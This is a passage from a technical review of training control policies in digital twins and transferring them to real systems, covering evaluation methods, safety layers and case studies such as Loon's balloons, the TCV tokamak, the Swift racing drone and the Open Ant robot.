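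An agent can exploit errors in a learned reward just as it exploits errors in the simulated physics. The researchers tested the reward network on 50 real recordings, and it identified completed steps almost perfectly. But all 50 recordings showed successful attempts, so the test doesn't show whether the network also rewards failed ones, which are common early in training.

### Value functions and corrections to a fixed policy

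Instead of a reward network, engineers can carry over the value function V that an agent learned in the twin. On the real system, the agent then receives

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The extra terms reward the agent for reaching states with high values in the twin, so it gets feedback at once instead of only after a distant success. For the tank, the twin's values are 8.75 when warm and 8.48 when cold. On a warm real tank, heating gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 8.75 − 8.75 = −0.28. Switching off gives −0.50 on average, because the tank turns cold half the time, so even an agent that looked only one step ahead would correctly choose to heat. The values come from an inaccurate twin, but they correctly rank a warm tank above a cold one, and the next state comes from the real tank.

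Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that adding terms of this form does not change which policy is best over the long run. A poor value function can therefore slow learning but not change its goal, as long as the agent still takes the whole future into account. According to Sun and colleagues, a method called SGFT also reduces how far ahead the agent looks. This makes learning easier, but the agent then depends on the twin's values for everything beyond that point. If those values are high for a dangerous state, the agent may keep returning to it.

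A twin-trained policy can also guide exploration without always controlling the robot. Xu and colleagues describe SimLauncher, in which such a policy proposes actions during training on the real robot and helps the critic learn.

Another option is to freeze the twin-trained policy and learn a correction to its actions:

a = π_twin(s) + c(s)

If a worn heater delivers 2 kW less than the policy commands, the correction can learn to add 2 kW. TRANSIC, which Sun and colleagues also describe, learns such corrections for robots from people who intervene when the policy goes wrong. The correction leaves the original skill intact and has less to learn than a new policy would. But a small correction can only adjust what the policy already does. If a robot has to approach an object from the other side, the correction would have to override the policy almost completely.

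### Retraining when the workspace changes

The methods so far use real experience to update the agent. If the twin is kept up to date, real measurements can instead update the twin, and the agent can then retrain in it. Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) did this in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* for an xArm5, a small robot arm that had to reach a cube without hitting an obstacle.

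A depth camera measures where the objects are, and software copies their positions into the twin. The virtual arm runs each attempt one or two seconds ahead of the real one. If the attempt succeeds, the real arm receives the same joint commands. Otherwise, the real arm doesn't move, and training resumes in the updated twin. A person can provide demonstrations by guiding the virtual arm with a virtual reality controller.

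When the researchers replaced the obstacle with a larger one, the old policy hit it. Retraining took 150,000 steps, about 15 per cent of the original training, and the real arm then avoided the obstacle. This still took about two hours with four training runs sharing a GPU, a long interruption for a production line.

The researchers compared SAC alone with two ways of using demonstrations. One adds a term to the policy's objective that pulls it towards the demonstrated actions. The other, their own, trains a separate imitation network that influences only the critic. They repeated the training six times and tested the results in the twin, including in three further scenes that they never set up for the real arm. The success rates imply that this many of the six runs produced a working policy:

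| Change in the scene | SAC alone | Imitation term | Separate imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger obstacle | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Added pillar | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Tall box as obstacle | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Moved goal | 4 | 2 | 4 |

No method worked reliably in all four scenes, so a system like this is not guaranteed to have a working policy after every change. Testing policies in the twin first still keeps many bad ones off the real arm.

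The camera updates the positions and sizes of objects in the twin, but not the physics. If a joint on the real arm wore out, the virtual arm would still succeed, so nothing would trigger retraining. The method also assumes that the scene barely changes in the one or two seconds between the virtual attempt and the real one, but a person's hand could move into the path in that time.

### Training the twin and the controller together

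Schena, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Twinning*, had earlier proposed updating the twin's physics and the controller in the same loop. After each run on the real system, the software does the following:

1. It adjusts unknown parameters, such as a wind turbine's power coefficient, until the twin reproduces the recorded run.
2. A model-free agent updates its policy from the real records.
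3. A second policy improves in the twin, using the twin's equations to calculate how each change in the policy would affect the result.
4. Both policies run in the twin. If the one currently in control repeatedly does worse, the other takes over the real system. If the policy that is not in control stops improving, it receives a copy of the other's network weights.

Unlike in most work in this field, the model-free agent learns from real data, while the competing policy is trained in the twin. The agent keeps learning even when the other policy is in control, because its algorithm is off-policy and can use the records of that policy's actions as demonstrations.

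The weak point is that the two policies are compared in the twin, where one of them was trained. That policy may have exploited the twin's errors, so the comparison favours it. If it is chosen and performs badly on the real system, the new recording can help to correct the twin, provided that one of the twin's adjustable parameters can represent the error.

Schena and colleagues tested the method on simplified simulations of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing drone and a tank of very cold liquid. The twin needed only a few rounds to fit the data, and each policy benefited from the other's learning. Because the tests used only simulations, they do not show how well the method would work on a real machine whose behaviour the twin's equations cannot reproduce.

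## Testing a policy before and during deployment

A high return in the twin used for training is weak evidence that a policy will work on the real system, because training favours policies that score higher in the twin than they would in reality. A test is more informative if it uses something that was not used in training, such as a different simulator, recordings of the real system or trials on it.

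### Replaying recorded actions

The cheapest test needs only logged data. As in system identification, engineers replay recorded actions in the twin, here from a single starting state, and compare the results with the recorded states. Aljalbout and colleagues define the *offline replay error* as

(1/T) Σ ‖ sₜ(twin) − sₜ(real) ‖²

where T is the number of steps. They consider a large error a strong sign of a large fidelity gap, although small differences at the start can also cause one.

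A small error is less conclusive, as the ANYmal audit showed, because the recording covers only the situations that one controller reached.

### Comparing several policies

If engineers have run several policies in both the twin and reality, they can check whether the policies that do better in one also do better in the other. The *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

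r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ is the score of policy i in the twin, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value near 1 means the twin's scores predict the real ones up to a constant shift and scale. If the value is near 0, an improvement in the twin is little evidence of a real improvement, so engineers have to check every change on the machine.

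Suppose four policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real system | Pessimistic twin | Close twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The pessimistic twin is wrong by 30 points for every policy, but it ranks them correctly, with a correlation of 1. The close twin is wrong by 5 points on average and has a correlation of 0.9, but it ranks B above A. Engineers who relied on it would install B and lose 10 points. The close twin would still be the better guide to whether any of the policies is good enough to release.

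*SimFoundry* (2026) points out that Pearson correlation does not directly measure ranking. Many robotics papers therefore also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. A policy's maximum rank violation is the largest difference in real score between it and any policy that the twin ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is none. The measure is the average of these values over all policies. For the close twin, it is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 5 points, and for the pessimistic twin it is zero.

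*DREAM* (2026) reports that simulated success in a reconstructed scene was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case, but the ranking of the policies held. A simulator can also help developers decide when to stop training. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), one policy's success at packing a toy peaked after 5,000 training iterations and had fallen sharply by 7,000 iterations, both in simulation and on the robot.

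Such agreement may not hold for policies trained by reinforcement learning in a twin. The policies in *DREAM* learned from demonstrations, so they could not learn to exploit errors in the simulator that tested them. A policy trained in the twin can learn to exploit the twin's errors, so tests there may overestimate its performance more than that of policies trained elsewhere.

The measures are also unreliable with few policies. *H2RBench* (2026) compares only four methods per task, so it pools 16 method-task pairs to calculate correlations. Because some tasks are easy both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation may be high even if simulation results don't correctly predict which method is best at a given task. *H2RBench* therefore also calculates rank violations, which compare methods within each task.

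Two policies with the same success rate can fail in different ways. One may miss an object harmlessly, while the other crushes it. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also checks whether changes to the scene, such as a new layout or different visual conditions, reduce the performance of the same policies in simulation and in reality.

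### When every variable looks right

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, a survey of learning in radio networks, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) share Tao and colleagues' concern that a twin can represent each variable accurately and still be misleading about policies.

Suppose a mobile phone cell is busy half the time and has poor reception half the time. In reality, both happen in the same hours, but the twin samples them independently. Each variable has the right distribution in the twin, but the two problems coincide only 25 per cent of the time there, compared with 50 per cent in reality. A policy that drops calls whenever they coincide will do so twice as often as the twin predicts.

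Averages can hide rare events. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network twin that matches average traffic but not rare bursts. It recommends comparing the extremes too, such as the delay that only 5 per cent of packets exceed.

Lu and colleagues propose judging a twin by its results for the control task, which they call policy-centred evaluation. It asks whether the twin and the real network agree on:

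- the performance figures that matter to the operator
- which actions are best in a given situation
- how often a policy breaks its limits
- how often it reaches each state
- which of several policies is better

For the heated tank, engineers would check whether switching the heater off is better than heating in the same situations in both the twin and the real tank. Accurate temperature forecasts alone would not be enough.

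*Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management* (2026) uses one such check for selecting among an antenna's many narrow beams. The score is the share of the twin's k best beams that are also among the k best in real measurements. If three of the twin's top five are in the measured top five, the score is 0.6. The check doesn't need a trained policy, but it covers only single decisions, and errors can build up over a sequence of decisions.

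### Failures that the simulator caused

Running the policy in a second simulator shows whether it depends on peculiarities of the first. The test cannot reveal errors that both simulators share, such as a missing battery model. A simulator from an untrusted supplier is a risk, because someone may have altered it so that policies trained in it misbehave.

Simulator errors can also make a good policy look bad. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) reports this problem in RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In one run, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark counted the run as a failure.

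The auditing tool SimuGuard records every physics step. It flags objects that move off after a contact faster than the robot or gravity could have moved them. It then replays the run exactly and repeats it with one simulation setting changed.

The cause was a fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, the physics engine. Some triangles in the basket's thin wall were so small that PhysX treated them as having no area. It then reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the wall, although they were not touching, and removed the overlap in one step by throwing the can away. When the researchers placed the can in 300 slightly different positions without a robot, PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of cases. MuJoCo did so in 5 per cent of cases when given the same overlaps.

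On five tasks with baskets or bowls, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an ejection. It is unclear whether the simulator caused all 40 failures. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with a limit on how fast the engine could push objects apart, 21 of the 40 became successes, but 10 earlier successes became failures.

With the threshold repaired, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before, and no object flew out. Its success on 39 other tasks hardly changed. Before the repair, RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations, which use the exact positions of objects, had failed in the same way. The repair also changed a ranking of five models, and the new order matched their order on a real robot.

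The problem was less serious on four other benchmarks, where removing the affected runs mostly changed success rates by a point or less. SimuGuard needs human review, because fewer than a third of the flags checked on two of those benchmarks were real errors.

Isaac Lab also uses PhysX, so such false contacts could affect training as well as testing. An agent that lost its reward whenever a correctly placed can flew away might learn not to put cans in baskets.

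### Bounding real performance with a few real trials

Trials on the real system are the most direct evidence, but a small number of trials leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a policy's true success rate is 70 per cent, the rate observed in 20 trials will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Simulated trials can reduce this uncertainty, even if the simulator is biased.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. Engineers draw test situations at random from those the policy will face. They run the policy in n of these situations both in reality and in simulation, and in N more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real average score is

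(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ

where Y is a real score and f a simulated one, both between 0 and 1. The simulator's bias cancels out on average, as in the control-variate method for training.

SureSim also returns an interval that contains the true average with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This guarantee holds for small samples and does not require an accurate simulator. It does require three things:

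- The situations are independent draws from the range of conditions that the policy will face.
- The scores have known upper and lower limits.
- Engineers can recreate each real situation in simulation.

The simulator affects only the width of the interval. It helps if the difference Y − f varies less than Y itself. Writing σ for the standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between real and simulated scores, this means

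σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f < σ_Y²,  or  ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y)

If real and simulated scores have equal variance, the correlation must therefore exceed 0.5. This correlation is calculated across test situations for one policy, unlike the earlier one, which was calculated across policies.

The results on a real robot arm fit this rule. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, SureSim needed over 25 per cent fewer real trials to reach the same precision as real trials alone. The reduction was over 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05.

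The experiments did not fully meet the method's assumptions because the real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used objects from another collection. The guarantee therefore depends on how similar the two sets were. It also covers only the average score, so a policy with a high lower bound may still fail dangerously in rare situations.

Simulation can replace many more real trials when it closely reconstructs individual events. *Sim2Val* (2025) recreated recorded driving scenes in a simulator and found a correlation of 0.995 between simulated and real values of one measure, the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. When combined with simulation, 138 real samples gave as narrow an interval as 807 real samples alone. Badithela and colleagues caution that control-variate intervals, which *Sim2Val* uses, can be too narrow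 in small samples. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to real and simulated trials that do not match one to one, using a neural network to relate the two.

Engineers often want to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, describe an interval that remains valid however often they look at the results. The idea is to bet against each possible success rate. To test a rate of 0.5, imagine starting with 1 unit of money and multiplying it after each real trial by

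1 + λ(y − 0.5)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 1, a success multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure halves it. If the true rate is 0.5, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Eight successes in a row would bring the money to 25.6 and rule out 0.5 at the 95 per cent level. The rates that no bet has ruled out form the interval.

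Simulators help to choose the size of each bet, so a more accurate simulator rules out wrong values sooner. The interval is still valid if the simulator is inaccurate, but it is wider. The real trials must still be independent and come from the same distribution, which would not be the case if the robot wore out during testing. Chen and Weng provide a proof and synthetic examples but report no tests on a robot.

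### From software to the proving ground

Car makers introduce real components in stages, so that a mistake shows up where it does the least damage:

1. In *model-in-the-loop* and *software-in-the-loop* tests, the policy, and then the code that will run in the car, controls a simulated vehicle.
2. In *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, the code runs on the car's own control computer, sometimes with real actuators, while the rest of the car remains simulated. This reveals delays and faulty connections.
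3. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* tests, the policy controls the real car, often with simulated traffic or a virtual road.
4. On a proving ground, the car drives on a closed site.

Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, took a steering policy for a small electric car through such a sequence. They trained policies with SAC, either in a simple geometric model of a car or in a detailed twin. Some of the training used paths from recorded real drives. They tested all the policies in the detailed twin and then, without further training, on the real car in a closed parking lot, a step they call vehicle-in-the-loop. The table gives the average distance from the intended path:

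| Training | Error in the detailed twin | Error on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, simulated and recorded paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed twin, simulated and recorded paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Detailed twin, simulated paths only | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

A policy trained in the simple model had the lowest error when tested in a second simulator, the detailed twin, but it was not the best on the road. Voogd and colleagues conclude that the detailed model was necessary for good transfer, partly because they could randomize its mass, suspension and tyres.

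The evidence is limited. The simulated tests covered eight paths but the real-world tests covered only four, and the policy from the simple model has no real-world result for one of those four. On the three paths that all the policies drove, the policy from the simple model averaged 49 cm and the best policy from the twin averaged 34 cm, but the two were almost equal on one of these paths.

The real car's steering wheel also locked at random in several trials, a fault that had not come up in simulation. The policy usually recovered.

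Policies for radio networks can be tested in similar stages. Lu and colleagues describe test sites where real radio equipment communicates through an emulated channel, which exposes late measurements and slow control messages. The next step can be *shadow deployment*, in which the new policy receives live data but the old controller stays in charge. Engineers can see whether the new policy responds in time and whether it proposes forbidden actions, but not what those actions would have led to, because the network never carries out any of the policy's actions. They can observe the effects of its actions in a limited release, in which the policy controls only some situations or a small part of the network.

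### Limits, fallback controllers and monitoring

No test covers every situation, so engineers also restrict what a policy can do in operation. The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on its actions. In the driving study, for example, the policies could turn the steering by at most about 10 degrees a second. A *shield* is more flexible. It checks each proposed action against the current state and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. For the heated tank, it could switch the heater off whenever the water level is too low, whatever the policy commands.

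A *fallback controller* takes over when the system leaves the conditions in which engineers trust the policy. It is usually simpler and less efficient than the policy, but better understood. The tank's old thermostat could serve as one. A drone in flight will fall if its motors stop, so doing nothing is not always a safe fallback.

A twin can also check actions before they take effect. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for mobile phone networks, where control programs may come from outside companies. A fast model predicts the result of each proposed action, and the system turns that prediction into a range by adding a margin based on recent prediction errors. It allows the action only if the whole range is safe. For example, if the delay limit is 50 milliseconds and the margin is 8, the system would block an action with a predicted delay of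 45 because the range would extend to 53.

The operator decides in advance what rate of wrong approvals is acceptable. In the experiments, the actual rate was roughly a tenth of the permitted one. Because of this caution, an energy-saving program achieved only about 40 per cent of the savings possible with perfect foresight. The limit applies to the rate over many actions, so it cannot guarantee that any particular action is safe.

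*OpenTwin* also monitors drift, the gradual change that makes a twin outdated. As limescale builds up in the heated tank, for example, the water warms more slowly than the twin predicts. A single surprising measurement may be noise, so the software accumulates evidence over time, using the same betting logic as Chen and Weng's intervals. When the evidence passes a threshold, the software refits the twin.

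Monitoring has to use the measured effects of actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the network returned a success message for a command that the base station had never applied. Lu and colleagues describe monitoring the policy's reward and response time, along with the network's performance. If performance stays poor, engineers can return to an earlier version of the policy while they retrain it, provided they have kept that version with its settings and a record of the twin it was trained in.

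## Results on robots, vehicles and industrial systems

Policies trained in simulation have controlled balloons, fusion experiments, racing drones and walking robots. The balloon controller entered commercial service, while the others ran in experiments. Some follow-up studies tested their controllers only in a simulator.

### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, provided internet access from helium balloons about 20 kilometres up. The balloons had no engines, so they could only climb or descend and otherwise moved with the wind. To stay near a ground station, a balloon had to find altitudes where the wind blew in a useful direction. It could measure the wind only at its own position and in its wake, so it relied on imperfect forecasts for other altitudes.

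In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), Loon's chief technology officer reports that the company's controller trained on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, which is more than a thousand years. Training took 40 days on a large group of computers, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The algorithm was a version of Q-learning in which a neural network predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average. The agent could climb, descend or stay at the same altitude. *How to Drive a Balloon* explains that the agent earned the full reward within 50 kilometres of the station, and that the reward halved with every further 100 kilometres.

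The simulator combined the physics of balloon flight with many wind scenarios, made by modifying historical weather data. Google's public successor, presented in *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022), models the gas temperature, the pump and the battery but simplifies the balloon's motion. The balloon moves sideways at exactly the speed of the wind and reaches its climbing speed instantly. Forecast errors are simulated by adding random noise to the wind. An agent that trains in many such winds has to learn a policy that tolerates wrong forecasts, much as in domain randomization.

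The baseline was StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had refined by hand for years. In a first test over Peru in July 2019, one balloon flew under each controller, and the one under the learned policy stayed closer to its target. A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days, with nearly 3,000 flight hours under the learned policy. Candido reports that the learned policy stayed in range more often and used less power than StationSeeker. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports that, in real tests, the learned policy spent 7 per cent more time on target and used about 4 watts less power.

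AI Business quotes larger figures from the team's research paper, with 55.1 per cent of the time spent within 50 kilometres, compared with 40.5 per cent for StationSeeker. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the 55 per cent to real flights, but a gain of 14.6 percentage points is hard to reconcile with the 7 per cent gain in real tests, so the larger figures probably come from the simulator. The difference between the two gains is a poor measure of the fidelity gap, because Loon chose a Pacific site for the real tests where StationSeeker already worked very well, leaving less room for improvement.

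The learned policy then became part of Loon's normal operations, including its commercial service in Kenya. Loon closed in 2021, so no later deployment has matched its scale. Later work has mostly used simulators. One exception is *Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation*, in which a policy trained with SAC steered a real balloon through artificial wind indoors and came within a median of 23.4 centimetres of its target.

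Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, questioned whether the problem needed model-free learning. Their controller uses a model of the balloon and the wind to plan 12 hours ahead, and replans every 72 minutes. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, it kept the balloon in range 39.4 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for Loon's policy. Each decision needed about 120 times as much computing but still took only 0.13 seconds.

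The test favoured the planner somewhat, because the planner used the test simulator's own model of the balloon, while Loon's policy had trained mainly in the company's internal simulator. But the planner also won with a much cruder model of the balloon. It lost its advantage only when the forecast errors were about three times their usual size, because it treats its wind estimates as exact. The study flew no real balloons, but it shows that a learned policy can beat a hand-designed rule without being the best available controller.

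### Plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it conducts electricity, away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for the TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. Each policy used magnetic and electrical measurements to set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

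The simulator computed the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal, the total current in the plasma, and the balance of forces that determines the plasma's shape. It did not model how heat and current spread within the plasma, and instead used a few numbers to represent the plasma's pressure, its electrical resistance and the distribution of its current. The researchers varied these numbers between rollouts, within ranges taken from earlier experiments. They also added the measured delays and noise of the sensors, and the delays and voltage errors of the power supplies, to the simulation.

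The simulation was slow, so training ran 5,000 copies in parallel and usually took one to three days. It used an actor-critic method that, like SAC, learns from a replay buffer. The policy network had to be small because it had only 50 microseconds to choose each action. The critic did not run on the tokamak, so it could be larger and have a memory. Training with a critic that had no memory produced clearly worse policies, even when that critic was several times larger.

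To discourage the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, Degrave and colleagues also ended a rollout with a large penalty when the plasma entered conditions that they knew the simulator represented poorly. They penalized coil currents near zero as well, because the real power supplies can get stuck at zero when a current changes direction. With this penalty, the policy learned to pass through zero with a higher voltage.

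The finished policies ran on the TCV with no further training. For the basic test, the researchers considered an error of up to 5 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 2 centimetres in its shape acceptable. These are the typical errors (root mean square):

| Experiment | Plasma current | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Tall, narrow plasma | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
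| Shape proposed for ITER, a larger tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity", a shape under study for its good confinement | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The plasma's shape is an estimate from magnetic measurements, typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so differences of a few millimetres mean little. Another policy kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test.

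The baseline is weaker than in the balloon case because Degrave and colleagues compared the policies with target accuracies, not with a conventional controller on the same tasks. A conventional system combines several controllers, which engineers have to redesign for each new plasma shape. The researchers say that their method greatly reduces this work and that existing methods could probably also have held two plasmas with much more effort, but they did not measure the effort. A conventional controller also ran the first 87 milliseconds of each experiment before the policy took over.

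A later study, *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), addressed an instability in the plasma's magnetic field. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) covers shutting the plasma down safely, using a learned model of its dynamics and experiments on the TCV tokamak.

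### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour, using video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built an autonomous racer called Swift, described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Separate software estimates the drone's position and speed from its camera and motion sensors. The policy receives these estimates instead of images and turns them into commands for thrust and rotation.

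The simulator included aerodynamic forces fitted to real flights. It also modelled the battery's falling voltage, which most robot simulators omit, and the low-level motor controller, whose commands it predicted with an error below 1 per cent. Training with PPO took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation.

At racing speed, camera images blur and the position estimates drift, which the first simulator did not include. The researchers corrected the simulator in four steps:

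1. The simulation-trained policy flew the real drone around the course in three rollouts, for about 50 seconds in total. A motion-capture system supplied accurate positions.
2. The researchers compared the drone's own estimates with these positions and fitted a random model of the errors.
3. They fitted a second model to the difference between the real and simulated accelerations.
4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy there for another 20 million steps.

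They did not randomize the drone's physical properties. A second round of data collection and training brought almost no further improvement.

Swift raced against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. A racer with an even chance in each race would win at least 15 of 25 about a fifth of the time, so this record alone does not show that Swift was better. Its times are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second faster than the best human one, and its lap times were lower on average and varied less. Of its ten defeats, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two occurred because Swift was slower.

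Swift also had some advantages unrelated to its training. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and had a sensor to measure the drone's motion, which pilots on the ground cannot feel. The pilots' cameras, however, delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: a policy without corrections, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic estimation errors, none of the alternatives completed a lap. The comparison was unfair to domain randomization because only Swift's policy had trained on the measured errors. When the alternatives received the same model of the estimation errors, they completed more of the track, but only Swift's policy completed it reliably.

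The corrections made Swift dependent on a particular track. Its vision software also relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Unlike a human pilot, Swift had not learned to keep flying after a crash.

Later projects relied less on special equipment. In April 2025, Abu Dhabi hosted a drone racing competition with $1 million in prize money. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the rules, which allowed each drone one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor. The events included a time trial on a 170-metre track, races with four drones, and duels between autonomous drones and human pilots. *MonoRace* (2026), which presents a winning single-camera system, reports that neural controllers trained with reinforcement learning are now the state of the art in drone racing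 and increasingly replace controllers that follow a planned path. *On Your Own* (2025) describes professional-level racing in arenas without external tracking equipment.

### A walking robot trained both ways

The Open Ant is a small four-legged robot that costs about 2,200 dollars to build. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026, *The Open Ant*) used it to test policies trained in simulation and to train policies directly on the robot. The task was to walk back and forth across a circle 60 centimetres wide. The reward was the distance covered in the required direction, measured with an overhead webcam.

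The researchers built the simulator in MuJoCo and calibrated it with simple measurements. They pressed one of the robot's legs down on a kitchen scale to measure the stiffness of its joints, and placed the robot on a tilted board to measure the friction of its feet. They took the motors' damping from the manufacturer's data sheet.

In early experiments, policies exploited the simulated contact between feet and floor by jittering the feet rapidly, which moved the simulated robot forward but not the real one. The researchers tested for this by sending rapid commands to the simulated motors, and adjusted the contact settings until the robot no longer slid. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly.

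They then trained 2,304 policies using SAC without domain randomization, each for 400,000 steps, or about 13 hours of walking. Training them all on one real robot would have taken three and a half years.

The researchers picked ten policies with simulated speeds between 13 and 23 centimetres a second and ran each for ten minutes on the real robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the policy that was fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. The robot's cable may explain part of the change, because it tangled in the legs more often under some policies. Running all ten took less than two hours, so it is practical to shortlist policies in simulation and choose among them by testing on the robot.

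### Learning on the robot itself

Lupu and colleagues also trained the Open Ant without a simulator, using two model-free methods, SAC and SARSA (a simpler relative of Q-learning). They ran five 80-minute trials with each method, and in every trial the robot learned to walk within about an hour. With SARSA, which chose among eight preprogrammed leg movements, it reached speeds of 2 to 4 centimetres a second.

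The agent trained on hardware, so it could not exploit errors in simulated physics. The jittering feet would have earned no reward on the real floor. An agent on hardware can still exploit errors in how its reward is measured, for example if the webcam misjudges the robot's position in certain poses.

Walking wore holes in the robot's feet until the researchers covered them with rubbery socks. The feet also ground dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction during training. A leg broke in one trial and took up to ten minutes to repair. Other trials stopped while a person untangled the cable. The researchers shortened the initial phase of random movements from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the robot.

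A cheaper version of the robot, at about 500 dollars, also learned to walk, but its motors tended to overheat, and one shut down after half an hour in a stress test with a heavy load. A robot that learns on hardware therefore needs stronger motors than the task itself requires. It also needs a task that rarely leaves it stuck. The Open Ant can keep walking after it rolls onto its back if its knees have their full range of movement, whereas someone would have to pick up a humanoid after every fall.

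Slow data collection limits what researchers can try. At SAC's pace, an 80-minute trial contains about 40,000 steps, a tenth of what each policy trained in simulation received. Before the SARSA trials, the researchers compared 100 combinations of settings in simulation, with ten runs each. Doing those thousand runs on the robot, at 80 minutes each, would have taken 56 days. They also checked their changes to SAC in simulation. So even the policies that learned only from real experience depended on the simulator for the design of their training.

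Both approaches worked for a light, sturdy robot on a flat floor, but the study does not show which produces better policies. The policies trained in simulation had different learning settings and ten times as much practice, and Lupu and colleagues say that the two sets of policies are not directly comparable. The results also do not establish that a racing drone or a tokamak could learn from scratch on hardware, where a random action can crash the drone or lose the plasma.

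### Larger robots and industrial plants

Larger walking robots also run policies trained in simulation, usually after careful fitting of the simulator to the robot. The Apollo humanoid walked with a policy trained in a twin fitted by system identification, and Fey and colleagues' corrected motor model improved a Unitree G1's running. These laboratory results compare training methods and do not show how long a robot could work without supervision.

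The distinction between tests on machines and tests on simulators is especially important for industrial plants. Schena and colleagues, for example, simulated both their wind turbine and their tank of very cold liquid. Of the systems with real tests, the tokamak is the closest to an industrial plant, since the policy had to work with existing sensors, power supplies and safety limits. But it ran for only a second or two at a time under expert supervision, whereas a cooling system or chemical plant has to run for months while its parts wear. Lupu and colleagues also cite work published in 2025 in which a simulation-trained policy succeeded on a gravitational wave observatory, though this too is a scientific instrument and not a production plant.

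Loon's controller comes closest to long-term industrial use. It ran continuously in changing weather on balloons that stayed up for months. A safety layer limited the policy's actions.

### What the successful cases have in common

The four main cases differ in several features that could affect transfer:

| System | Physics in the simulator | Contact with solid objects | What the policy receives | Room for error |
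|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | Balloon flight, with random forecast errors | None | Wind estimates and the balloon's state | 50 km |
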